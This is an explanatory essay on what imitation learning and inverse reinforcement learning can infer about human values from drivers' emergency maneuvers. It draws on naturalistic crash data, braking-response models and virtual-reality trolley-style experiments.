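# What imitating human behavior in emergencies can teach a machine about values

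## Imitation, values and the problem with emergencies

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of people. Developers of robots and self-driving cars use it because showing a machine how to do something is often easier than describing it. Most recordings show people doing ordinary things at an ordinary pace, but a few show people in an emergency, acting before they had time to think. It is not obvious what a program should learn from those few.

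Suppose a driver is going down a residential street at 40 km/h when a child runs out from between two parked cars. The driver wrenches the wheel to the left, misses the child and hits a car parked on the other side. Nobody is hurt. The driver's car has recorded camera images, steering angle and pedal positions throughout, and an engineer adds the log to a driving program's training data. Some months later, another child runs out in front of a car the program is driving, and it swerves.

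The machine may have learned that a child matters more than a car door, or that a shape appearing suddenly on the right goes with turning the wheel left, and the log fits both equally well.

### Copying the act

The log is a demonstration: a recorded piece of human behavior, situation by situation and action by action, that serves as training data. What the engineer wants to get from it is a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. The plainest route is behavior cloning. It treats the task as ordinary supervised learning, the same kind that teaches a program to label photographs: the situation is the input, whatever the human did counts as the right answer, and training adjusts the program until its answers match. With N recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, training looks for the settings θ of the policy π that make the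 recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the same objective, written as an average, and credits the method to a 1991 paper by Pomerleau.

Suppose ten drivers meet the same child in the same spot, and nine swerve and one brakes. The formula's sum is then largest when the policy swerves with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1. This would be true even if braking had been a much better choice, because the formula has no term for outcomes, such as injury to the child or damage to the car. Imitation therefore relies on the assumption, stated explicitly in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), that the expert acts optimally. That is close enough to true for a commuter keeping to a lane on a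 dry road, but it is in doubt for a driver with less than a second to act.

Cloning can still be a good method. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that competing trial-and-error methods could not. It also warns that a program with a low copying error can still fail once it is in control, because small mistakes can lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered. Those failures come from imperfect copying, whereas the problem with the swerve would remain even if the copy were perfect.

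### Learning what the act was for

A reward function scores how good each outcome is, and researchers use it as a formal stand-in for a person's values. The driver's reward function might assign −1,000,000 to a hurt child, −1 to a dented car and −0.01 to a hard stop. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain observed behavior. A program with that reward function can then plan its own actions, including ones the human never took.

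Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A program that clones the expert's driving learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. A program that tries to infer the reward might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and then find such roads elsewhere. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of notes from the Stanford course on which the textbook is based, lists as one limit of cloning that it provides no way to understand why the expert acted as they did.

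On the residential street, copying what the driver did and learning what the driver cares about lead to different behavior. The driver's log contains a stretch, perhaps most of a second, in which the child is in view and the wheel does not move, because human eyes and muscles take time to react. A perfect copy reproduces this delay. At 40 km/h, the car travels about five and a half meters in every half second of it, which might have been enough to stop in. A program with the driver's values and faster sensors would just brake. If someone had been in the parked car, the driver, who had no time to look before swerving, would have been horrified to find out afterwards. The copy would reproduce the swerve without learning that the driver would object to it. People can also disapprove of their own demonstrations when they weren't rushed. In an experiment described in the Stanford notes, people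 who had demonstrated good driving in a simulator later thought they had driven too aggressively.

Inferring the reward function instead does not solve the problem, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behavior optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a stronger result by splitting a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy no matter what the reward is.

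At least three kinds of driver could have made the swerve and left the same log. One wants to spare the child and steers competently. Another wants nothing and turns the wheel mechanically. A third wants to hit the child but always does the opposite of what would achieve that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help tell them apart either, since the third driver takes about as many words to describe as the first.

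People rule out the backwards driver by making assumptions about how human beings work. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs some such assumptions built in, because it can never learn them from observation alone. The assumption that people mostly do what serves their ends works well enough in calm conditions but is weakest in an emergency. The usual softened version, the Boltzmann model, assumes only that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

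### Value, habit or panic

On the most flattering reading, the driver swerved because the child mattered more than the car. The act looks sincere because it was unrehearsed, with no time to think about onlookers or insurers, and because it left the driver with a smashed fender.

Observers do read quick acts this way. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about two men who each find a wallet full of cash in a parking lot. Justin decides quickly what to do and Nate deliberates for a long time. Participants thought better of Justin's character than Nate's when both men handed the wallet in, and worse of it when both kept the money. They took speed as a sign of certainty, rating Justin's certainty at 6.2 and Nate's at 2.3 on a seven-point scale, and that gap statistically accounted for the difference in the moral verdicts. A second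 experiment, about a mother who takes either three seconds or three days to decide on a corrupt offer for her son, found the same pattern, though only weakly when she refused. The experiments show how people judge quick decisions, but not whether those judgments are right, and even three seconds is much longer than a swerve takes.

The child's importance may also have played no part in the driver's response. A reflex, in the broad sense, is any fast response that a stimulus sets off without deliberation. A habit is a learned response tied to a cue, and it persists even when the person no longer wants its outcome. Drivers spend years steering around potholes, cyclists and open car doors, and anything looming on the right might set off the same arm movement. For convenience, the habit reading covers both reflex and habit, since in each a cue triggers a movement without any weighing of what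 is at risk.

Panic is different again, because it makes people choose worse under threat. Acting fast is not in itself panic, since a goalkeeper acts fast and often well. In *Cars gone wild*, Schmidt and Young (2010) describe a driver who means to brake but presses the accelerator by mistake. The car surges, so the driver presses harder on what seems to be the brake. The car goes faster still, and in the few seconds before the crash the panicked driver cannot work out what is wrong. If the swerve was made in a similar panic, its direction and force are mostly noise, and a slightly different glance would have produced a different act.

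Emergencies are also rare, which gives more reason to suspect that the behavior recorded in them is noise. A program that trains on thousands of lane changes can average out the occasional clumsy one. But even large collections of recorded crashes contain only a handful of swerves around children, so each clumsy swerve has a large effect on what the program learns.

A single swerve may well combine all of these: a reflex starts it, habit determines the direction, panic makes the driver turn the wheel too far, and the driver really does care about the child. Even then, the readings still have different implications for what a program should keep.

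### Would the driver have swerved for a box?

One way to make progress is to ask whether the act was sensitive to the stakes, that is, whether it would have been different if something else had been at risk. For example, we can ask whether the person would have acted the same way if an empty cardboard box had been in the child's place and the rest of the street had been unchanged.

| In the road | What a collision would destroy | Driver who responds to the stakes | Driver who does not |
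|---|---|---|---|
| A child | A life | Swerves into the parked car | Swerves into the parked car |
| A cardboard box | A box | Brakes, or runs it over | Swerves into the parked car |

The two drivers are identical in the first row, which is the only row a crash log contains. To tell them apart, someone has to find or stage the situation in the second row.

Psychologists have been running a version of this test on rats for decades. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then pairs the pellets with sickness, away from the lever, until the rat no longer wants them, and afterwards lets it press the lever again without delivering any pellets. A rat that was pressing to get the pellets slows down, while one that was pressing out of habit carries on,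 even though it would refuse a pellet if it got one.

The lever and the cage stay the same throughout, and only the worth of the outcome changes. That makes the rat experiment a cleaner test than the cardboard box, which differs from a child in how it looks and moves as well as in what it is worth. A driver who swerves for a child but not for a box could be responding to the shape. A lifelike dummy that the driver knows is a dummy would be closer to the rat experiment.

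Bouton's experiments also bear on which responses become habits. In one set, a tone signaled that pressing might earn food, and it did on about half of the tones. After 66 sessions and roughly a thousand rewarded presses, those rats were still pressing to get the pellet rather than out of habit. When pressing earned food on every tone, a habit formed. Bouton's explanation is that attention to an act fades once its reward is fully predictable. Drivers are very different from rats, but if the idea carries over, easing off at the sight of brake lights is a good candidate for a habit, and swerving around a child, which most drivers never do even once, is a poor one. On the habit reading, the swerve would then have to come from reflex or from habits learned in ordinary steering.

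Real crashes provide some evidence about the second row. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety research group, found that nearly 37 percent of deaths in US road-debris crashes between 2011 and 2014 resulted from a driver swerving to avoid an object. The Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) attributes 433 deaths to debris crashes between 2018 and 2023, and reports that crashes after an attempt to avoid the debris tended to be more severe than crashes in which car and debris collided.

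So some drivers do swerve for objects, with terrible results. We can't tell how many from these figures, because they leave out every swerve that ended well and every driver who ran over the object without harm. Much of the debris is vehicle parts and building materials, and steering away from a length of timber at highway speed may be sensible self-protection. A driver with half a second to react may also be unable to tell a box from a child, and for that driver swerving for everything is a reasonable rule because children matter. Failing the test is therefore informative only if the driver could see what the object was.

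Passing the test is not proof of caring either. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the box as well as the child, so a driver who cares about nothing could in principle respond to one and ignore the other. Treating the difference as a sign of caring requires an assumption about people. That assumption seems mild, and it is far weaker than assuming that the driver acted optimally.

### Right aim, wrong pedal

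An action can also reflect what is at stake and still be badly executed. News 12 The Bronx, a local news station, reported on a driver who hit two children, aged 13 and 8, as they ran across a street. Police said the driver had gone onto the sidewalk to avoid them. Both children had only minor injuries. The driver might well have stayed on the road if they had been a pair of boxes. A program that copied the maneuver would learn to drive onto the sidewalk.

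Pedal errors are an even starker case, and many begin without an emergency. Schmidt and Young went through North Carolina police reports from 1979 to 1995 and found 3,740 crashes that began with a foot on the wrong pedal or slipping off the right one. They classed 3,151 of these, about 84 percent, as unhurried. If a child were in front of the car in one of these crashes, the driver would want to stop for the child's sake, but the log would show a child ahead and the accelerator down, and cloning would make that pairing more probable.

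## What drivers do in the last seconds before a crash

Schmidt and Young had to work from police reports. Officers write these after the crash, based on skid marks and what people tell them, so they often have to guess whether and when the driver braked. A naturalistic driving study avoids this guesswork by recording ordinary people for months as they drive instrumented vehicles in real traffic, so the cameras are already running when an emergency happens.

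The main source of such recordings is the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) in the US. Between 2010 and 2013, it followed more than 3,000 drivers at six sites over tens of millions of kilometers. Cameras filmed the road and the driver's face, radar tracked the vehicles ahead, and other sensors logged speed and acceleration.

### How an emergency gets into the data

Software picks out candidate moments, for example by searching for hard braking, and people then watch the video to decide what happened. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) gives the definitions these reviewers use. A crash is any contact with an object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy, so it includes many bumps that nobody would report to the police. A near-crash is an event that requires a rapid evasive maneuver close to the vehicle's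 limits. As a rough guide, this means braking at more than 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity) or steering hard enough to accelerate the car sideways at more than 0.4 g. The reviewers also mark where the driver was looking and when the driver first visibly reacted, even if the reaction was only a change of expression or a leg moving toward the brake.

Software finds near-crashes largely by the violence of the maneuver, so nearly every near-crash in the data contains a maneuver, as Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*. If a driver sees a pedestrian and does nothing, and the pedestrian jumps clear, the car's sensors register a smooth drive and a reviewer may never see the event. Near-crashes can therefore show how drivers respond, but they are a poor guide to how often drivers respond.

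### When the braking starts

Markkula and colleagues studied 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes in which the recorded driver was closing on a vehicle ahead. Of these, 46 crashes and 211 near-crashes came from SHRP 2. The other 100 events came from cars, trucks and buses in commercial fleets in the US and four African countries.

For the events with braking, they fitted three straight lines to the recorded acceleration: a flat stretch before the driver brakes, a slope while the braking builds up, and another flat stretch at maximum braking. For example, if the deceleration grows by 5 m/s² every second until it reaches 7 m/s², the slope lasts 1.4 seconds. The fit gives a start time, a rate of build-up and a maximum for each driver. It was good enough to use in 282 of 301 events, which suggests that the responses were fairly orderly, since a driver stamping on and off the pedal would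 not produce that shape.

To say whether a driver braked early or late, one needs a measure of how urgent the situation was. Markkula and colleagues used looming, the growth of an approaching object's image on the eye. Let θ be the angle that the car ahead takes up in the driver's view, and θ̇ the rate at which that angle grows. Their measure, inverse tau, is the ratio of the two, and it is roughly equal to the closing speed v divided by the gap d:

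$$\tau^{-1} = \frac{\dot{\theta}}{\theta} \approx \frac{v}{d}$$

If a 20 m gap is closing at 4 m/s, a collision is 5 seconds away and inverse tau is 4/20 = 0.2 per second. A driver can see this without knowing either the distance or the speed. A car 1.8 m wide takes up about 0.09 radians at 20 m, and at that closing speed the angle grows by about 0.018 radians per second. Dividing the growth rate by the angle also gives 0.2 per second, and the car's width cancels out.

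That value was a good marker for when people brake. In 142 events, the driver had been looking away, and inverse tau was already 0.2 or above when they looked back. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average. In another 122 events, the driver was watching the road as inverse tau rose past 0.2. Of these drivers, 80 began braking within the following second, 20 had already started, and 22 took longer. The more urgent the situation was when a driver started to brake, the faster the braking built up.

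Earlier research had treated braking as a reaction to a discrete event, typically the brake lights of the car ahead coming on, and put the delay for a surprised driver at about 1.5 seconds. The recordings don't fit that account well. In the 90 events where the brake lights came on while the driver was watching, more than half of the drivers braked over a second later, and a few took five or six seconds. In most of the other events, the lights were on the whole time. Markkula and colleagues conclude that drivers respond rather quickly to looming, which may build up long after the brake lights come on.

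Markkula and colleagues accept that the way the events were chosen may distort the numbers somewhat, since drivers who braked sooner would have avoided a near-crash and dropped out of the data. But they argue that this would not explain why so many reactions come just after the threshold and so few come much later. They also used the pattern from the recordings to predict average reaction times in four simulator studies, where every participant counts however early they brake. The predictions accounted for 73 percent of the variation in those averages.

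Drivers had hardly any time to deliberate in these events. In 176 of 192 cases, braking began within half a second of the driver's first visible reaction, and the median difference was zero. The same trigger seems to have caused both. This timing fits the view that emergency actions are habits, but it also fits a driver who cares a great deal and has a fast, well-practiced way of acting on that care.

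### Braking with a free lane alongside

Drivers' choice of maneuver might reveal more than its timing. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) examines 286 events, all between light vehicles. The driver only braked in 255 of them and also steered into another lane in the other 31. Reviewers judged that 180 of the drivers had a feasible escape path to the side. At most 31 of those drivers changed lanes, so at least 149 stayed in their lane and only braked.

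Only 8 of the 286 events ended in a crash, so braking was enough for nearly all of these drivers, at least with whatever the other driver did to help. Someone who had calmly weighed braking against changing lanes might well have braked too, since changing lanes at short notice brings its own risks. So their braking doesn't show that they acted mechanically or never considered changing lanes.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which maneuver each driver would use. They report that it was about 96 percent accurate with all their variables and 83 percent accurate with the six most informative. Those six were the time to collision when the threat first became visible, the time to collision when the driver first reacted, whether there was an escape path, how long the driver had been watching the threat,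 and the length and angle of the driver's last glance away.

These percentages are probably too high. Because steering was rare, the researchers copied the 29 usable steering events until they had 232, nearly as many as the braking events. They set aside 30 percent of the data for testing, but the accuracy they report fits a test set of 145 events, far more than 30 percent of the original data. So copies of the same event probably ended up in both the training and test data, and the forest could score well on events it had been trained on. Always guessing "brakes only" would be right for 89 percent of the 286 real events, though for only about half of a balanced set. The escape-path variable also has a problem, because reviewers coded it from video of the whole event, and a reviewer who has just watched a driver change lanes is unlikely to record that there was nowhere to go.

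The order of the actions is more informative than the forest. All the drivers who steered had braked first. In some videos, a driver braked, then realized the next lane was safe and moved over. This looks like a quick, nearly automatic response followed by a choice that took account of where the car would end up. If so, a single emergency log can contain behavior that mostly reflects looming and, a second or so later, behavior that reflects the driver's aims, and behavior cloning treats both the same way.

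### Drivers who do nothing

Police data suggest that most drivers in a crash never try to avoid it. Kaplan and Prato (2012), in *The application of the random regret minimization model to drivers’ choice*, studied avoidance maneuvers using the General Estimates System, a national US crash database. According to Sarkar and colleagues, another 2012 analysis of that database by the pair found no avoidance response in 68 percent of crashes. *Braking News* (2012) also reports that most drivers failed to act, and that drivers rarely used the maneuvers associated with less severe crashes.

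Recordings show drivers reacting more often than the police-based figure suggests, although the rate varies with the kind of crash. The 100-Car Study, a forerunner of SHRP 2, followed 100 instrumented vehicles for a year and recorded 69 crashes. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found a driver reaction in 45 of the 68 crashes that could be classified, but in only 5 of the 14 crashes with a vehicle ahead. For SHRP 2, the slides for *Near Crash Characteristics Among Risky Drivers Using the SHPR2 Naturalistic Driving Study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues) show an evasive maneuver in 68 percent of at-fault crashes, which happens to match the police-based figure for drivers who did nothing.

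| Crashes | Share in which the driver responded |
|---|---|
| Police-based data | 32% |
| 100-Car Study, all crashes | 66% |
| 100-Car Study, vehicle ahead | 36% |
| SHRP 2, at-fault crashes | 68% |
| Rear-end crashes in Markkula's data, driver looked at the road before impact | 90% |

The disagreement comes partly from missing evidence. Late or gentle braking may leave nothing for an officer to find, and Sarkar and colleagues note that over 60 percent of responses in police-based data of this kind were coded as "unknown". The rest of the disagreement seems to come mostly from where drivers were looking. Markkula and colleagues excluded 11 events in which the driver's eyes were still off the road at the collision or the closest approach, and 13 in which the driver's eyes had been closed. In the remaining 99 crashes, only 10 drivers did nothing. Drivers nearly always respond if they see the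 car ahead, and many who do nothing never saw it.

A driver's failure to act can mislead anyone trying to work out what drivers value. Kaplan and Prato's regret model assumes that drivers pick the maneuver they expect to regret least. If a model like that includes "no maneuver" among the options, a driver who hit a car while reading a text message will seem to have preferred the crash to braking. Avoiding this mistake requires knowing where the driver was looking, which a log of the road and the pedals does not record.

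Age affects how well drivers respond more than it affects which maneuver they choose. Seacrist and colleagues compared 2,916 at-fault near-crashes among teenagers, young adults, adults aged 35 to 54 and people over 70. Overall, 73 percent of the drivers braked and 23 percent braked and steered, and no single maneuver was significantly more common in one age group than another. But in rear-end near-crashes, the oldest drivers began braking with an average of 3.0 seconds left before a collision, compared with 4.2 seconds for drivers aged 20 to 24, and then had to brake harder. The oldest drivers had about 3 near-crashes for every crash, while drivers aged 35 to 54 had more than 24. Seacrist and colleagues suggest slower reactions or weaker eyesight as the reason, neither of which would mean that older drivers care less about avoiding a crash.

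### Building up to the brake

A fixed looming threshold describes the average driver but doesn't explain why some people who are watching the road brake before inverse tau reaches 0.2 and others long after. Markkula and colleagues favor evidence accumulation, in which the brain adds up noisy signals that braking is needed and the foot moves when the total reaches a threshold. Looming adds to the total, and brake lights can too, while anything suggesting that the problem will go away subtracts from it.

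Suppose, in a simplified model, that evidence builds at a rate equal to inverse tau, with no noise, and that drivers brake once it adds up to 0.15. One driver looks up from a phone 5 seconds before a collision, when inverse tau is 0.2, and brakes about 0.7 seconds later. Another looks up with 2 seconds left, when inverse tau is 0.5, and brakes after less than 0.3 seconds. The second driver brakes sooner after looking up because the evidence builds faster, not because that driver is more alert or cares more about the outcome.

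Some of the slowest responses may occur because drivers see evidence that they won't need to brake. Markkula and colleagues describe videos, which they call anecdotal evidence, of a car ahead that signals to leave the motorway but then stays in its lane and stops. The driver behind expects the lane to clear and brakes very late. Someone who saw only the log could mistake the late braking for indifference or for freezing in panic.

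Another approach builds on expectations like these and treats emergencies as surprises. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) applies it to real traffic. The simplest measure the paper discusses is the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer had given to what happened. If I thought there was an even chance that a car would pull out, I get one bit of surprise when it does, and if I had put the chance at one in a hundred, I get between six and seven. The researchers got the probabilities from a program that had learned from recorded traffic to predict where vehicles will be. They compared its earlier predictions with what the vehicles did in two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly in the middle of a right turn.

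Surprise helps explain why a driver drops one plan and looks for another, but not which new plan the driver picks. A child and a cardboard box can be equally unexpected, so a measure of improbability would give them the same score.

### A simulated driver with preferences

A model that detects danger also needs some account of which outcomes are better before it can choose a response. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can both detect danger and judge outcomes. The team came from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, a self-driving car company that also uses a related model of an attentive driver as a benchmark. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act so that they observe what they expect and prefer. A fish, for instance, expects and prefers to be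 in water.

The simulated driver works in small time steps. It perceives another vehicle by the visual angle that vehicle takes up and how fast the angle grows, so it misses slow changes far away. It then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, giving more weight to those that obey traffic rules. It keeps its current plan as long as that plan looks acceptable. Once enough evidence has accumulated that the plan is going badly, it samples a limited number of new plans and adopts the best.

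In one run, the car ahead braked hard while both were traveling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence for a new plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals. The total, 1.4 seconds, is close to the traditional reaction time for a surprised driver, although the simulation has no fixed reaction time built in.

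Schumann and colleagues tested the model in three scenarios. They set its parameters by hand to fit human behavior in the first two and kept them unchanged for the third.

- **A car ahead brakes.** In 896 simulations, response times grew with the initial gap much as a meta-analysis had found for people. The simulated driver braked harder in more urgent situations, as drivers in the recordings do.
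- **An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane.** In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, most people escaped when the car crossed at a steep angle or came only partly into their lane. When it came straight at them, most people crashed. The model matched this pattern, with collisions in 82 percent of the head-on runs.
- **A car turns right into the driver's lane without yielding.** A Canadian simulator study had used one version in which the car first waited at the stop line and another in which it never stopped. People mostly avoided the first car and often hit the second, and the model did the same. Its median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

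The team then removed the mechanisms one at a time. Without evidence accumulation, the simulated driver reacted much too early. Without uncertainty about where the other car would go, it avoided every collision in the second and third scenarios, unlike real people. Removing the bias toward lawful behavior also eliminated nearly all the collisions at the intersection. People seem to crash there partly because they expect the other driver to yield.

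A driver who brakes, hesitates over which way to steer and then hits an oncoming car head-on could easily look panicked. In the model, that outcome comes from real uncertainty about the other car's path, a reasonable expectation that it will return to its own lane, and a limit on how many plans the driver can consider. When Schumann and colleagues raised that limit tenfold, the head-on collision rate fell from 82 to 52 percent. The limit is the same in calm driving as in an emergency, so the model reproduces the crashes without assuming that judgment gets worse under threat. The crashes are therefore weak evidence that the drivers in Leeds panicked, though the model doesn't prove that they stayed calm.

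The preferences are effectively a reward function. The simulated driver scores plans higher if they keep its desired speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safety margin, and prevent collisions or at least reduce the speed of impact. It also favors plans that bring useful information, but removing that preference made little difference in these scenarios. The driver chooses a maneuver by trading off these preferences. It tends to brake at low speed, where slowing down lowers a plan's score only slightly, and is more inclined to swerve at high speed.

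The list doesn't include who is in the other vehicle, or whether anyone is. A model can evidently reproduce much of human emergency driving without that information. This doesn't show that human drivers have no preference about whom to spare. In all three scenarios the thing to avoid was another vehicle, so even a strong preference for sparing children would not have changed any of the results.

### Urgent is not the same as important

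All of this evidence shows that drivers are sensitive to urgency, meaning how soon a collision will come. Sensitivity to stakes would mean responding to what the collision would destroy. Urgency varies a great deal in rear-end data, but the stakes vary very little because there is nearly always a car, truck or bus ahead with at least one person in it.

Inverse tau doesn't reflect the stakes, because the object's width cancels and no other property of the object enters into it. The rate of expansion, θ̇, described the recordings about equally well, with a cutoff near 0.02 radians per second. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, a car 1.8 m wide reaches that cutoff at about 19 m, while a child 0.4 m wide doesn't reach it until about 9 m. A driver who responded to expansion alone would therefore brake later for the child than for the car. That difference would come from the geometry of the eye and would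 not be evidence of what the driver valued.

Rear-end conflicts do vary in how hard the impact would be. A 20 m gap closing at 4 m/s and a 100 m gap closing at 20 m/s both give an inverse tau of 0.2, but the second collision would involve 25 times as much energy. Markkula and colleagues tried a measure that also includes the driver's own speed, but it predicted the start of braking less well than looming did. They tentatively suggest that drivers in critical situations don't consider their own speed when deciding to brake, although it does seem to matter in routine driving. If that is right, drivers start braking without considering at least one thing they would care about on reflection. The result covers only the moment when braking begins, so later choices could still depend on speed.

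Trucks and buses offer another possible test, because hard braking can throw unbelted passengers forward or make a trailer jackknife. Drivers of these vehicles increased their braking more slowly and reached a lower maximum. Markkula and colleagues suggest that concern for passengers and cargo may be a reason, but heavy vehicles also have weaker brakes in practice, and the recordings can't separate the two explanations.

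Accumulation models allow a sharper test. If drivers add up only looming, they should react equally fast to a child and a box of the same size on the same path. The model of Schumann and colleagues instead accumulates how bad the current plan looks given the driver's preferences. With a much larger penalty for hitting a child, that model should react to the child sooner than to the box. A difference in reaction time, with size and motion held equal, would therefore be evidence that the stakes affect the response before the driver has had time to think. The current model would need changes before it could be used for this test, because its looming-based perception suits objects straight ahead, and detecting a pedestrian who steps in from the side would require other cues.

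Recorded traffic contains some of the relevant events. The rates and mileages that Seacrist and colleagues report imply that about 85 of their 2,916 at-fault near-crashes involved pedestrians or cyclists and about 10 involved animals. Crashes are even rarer. In *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, Seacrist, Maheshwari and colleagues reviewed 369 at-fault crashes from SHRP 2. Of these, 4 involved a pedestrian or cyclist, 1 involved an animal, and more than half were road departures.

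The filters in both studies also removed much of the data needed to test the effect of stakes. The researchers wanted to prevent injuries, so they dropped minor events involving squirrels or traffic cones. They also excluded events that were not the driver's fault, including those where a deer suddenly appeared. But a swerve for a squirrel is close to the missing second row of the child-and-box comparison, and a deer that suddenly appears is more like a child running into the road than a braking car is.

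A comparison of how drivers maneuver for pedestrians, deer and squirrels could start from those discarded events. It would be rough, because deer turn up on fast rural roads at dusk and pedestrians mostly on slow streets in town, where braking works better anyway. Separating the effect of the stakes from that of the setting requires a simulator, where an experimenter can put a child or a box in the same place at the same moment, although the driver knows that neither is real.

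## Choices in simulated crashes that cannot be avoided

Most simulator experiments that vary who or what is at risk also make the crash unavoidable, so the driver can only choose what to hit. The design comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

### Seventeen obstacles and an empty lane

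*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at Osnabrück University in Germany in which 105 people drove a virtual car on a two-lane suburban road. Participants wore a headset, changed lanes with the arrow keys and could not brake. Fog hid the road ahead until two obstacles appeared, one in each lane. The researchers varied the car's speed and the distance of the fog to give people either 4 seconds or 1 second to choose a lane. A rising tone signaled how much time was left, and the screen faded to black just before impact.

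The 18 options were an empty lane and 17 obstacles, which included objects, animals, people of different ages, and groups. Each participant made nine choices with 4 seconds and nine with 1 second. After the researchers excluded four people, they had 909 choices in each condition, or about six for each of the 153 possible pairs. They excluded three of the four for going against their model's predictions more than half the time, which makes the model look slightly better than it is.

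That model is a value-of-life model, which gives each obstacle a single number. The probability that a driver ends up in the left lane is

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-X}}, \qquad X = \omega_{\text{right}} - \omega_{\text{left}} + s\,\omega_s + \omega_b$$

Here ω_right and ω_left are the values of the obstacles in the two lanes, so a more valuable obstacle on the right makes the driver more likely to go left. The variable s is 1 or −1 depending on the lane the car started in. The coefficient ω_s captures any tendency to stay in that lane or leave it, and ω_b captures any general preference for one side of the road. Without the terms for these two tendencies, this is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options.

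For example, in the 4-second condition, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 means a driver facing both would spare the boy about 65 percent of the time.

When people had 4 seconds to choose, the model correctly predicted 91.6 percent of the choices it had not been fitted to. A model with a separate parameter for every pair of obstacles did slightly worse, at 89.3 percent. A model with only five values did almost as well as the first, at 91.2 percent: one each for an empty lane, objects, animals, single humans, and groups. Distinguishing children from adults, or dogs from deer, hardly improved the predictions.

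These participants were clearly sensitive to the stakes. If they had steered away from whatever was in front of them, all 17 obstacles would have had about the same value.

### One second instead of four

When one lane was empty, hitting the obstacle in the other was almost certainly a mistake. People did this in 2.8 percent of such trials when they had 4 seconds and in 12.0 percent when they had 1 second. The design implies only about 100 of these trials per condition, so these rates correspond to roughly 3 and 12 mistakes.

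The model's accuracy fell to 80.8 percent in the 1-second condition, and the range of the fitted values halved. If the values of two obstacles were originally 2 points apart, the model would predict that drivers spare the more valuable one 88 percent of the time. Halving the gap to 1 point lowers that prediction to 73 percent. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether people's preferences had weakened or they had just made more slips.

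People changed lanes more often when they had less time, rather than freezing. They averaged 1.04 changes per trial with 1 second and 0.82 with 4 seconds. They showed a small bias toward staying in the starting lane, but only in the 4-second condition. Their mistakes included switching into the wrong lane, not just running out of time to switch. If running out of time had caused the mistakes, the bias should have been larger in the 1-second condition.

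Two other experiments found something similar. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) had 93 people choose between pairs of humans, with either about 4 seconds or between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds to respond. Across all conditions, participants saved children about 90 percent of the time and elderly people about 10 percent. Under the tighter limit, the preference for the young shrank by roughly a third on the scale of the study's model, and people were no more inclined to stay in their lane. In an online experiment, *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 participants watched videos of an automated car and could change its lane. They mostly avoided a group of five pedestrians, but were more likely to steer into the group with 1 second left than with 2 or 3.

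So people seem to prefer humans over animals, and animals over objects, even when rushed, while finer distinctions become less clear. In the 2017 experiment, the values for groups were no longer well separated from those for single people when participants had only a second. The difference between one person and several is morally significant, but it may be harder to see at a glance than the difference between a person and a goat.

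What people care about may also influence their hurried choices. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 studies, describes an experiment in which Zhou and Zhu prompted some participants to think like parents before a virtual drive. Those participants hit the child less often than others did when they had to decide fast, but not when they had more time. The effect was not significant when the fast and slow decisions were combined, so I wouldn't put much weight on it until someone replicates it.

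### A bus, a truck and no brakes

The participants in Osnabrück knew a choice was coming. Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019), in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, tried to catch drivers by surprise. Sixteen people sat in a full-size car in front of large screens and drove for at least ten minutes without incident. Then a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into their lane, and their brakes stopped working. They could steer left into the bus, steer right into barriers, or hit the truck head-on. Nobody had told them the experiment was about ethics, and when they described the crash afterwards, none of them called it an ethical choice.

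Seven of the 16 drivers did something that spared the bus. The researchers then showed all 16 drivers a video of the crash and asked for the most ethical response. Eleven chose one that would have spared the bus.

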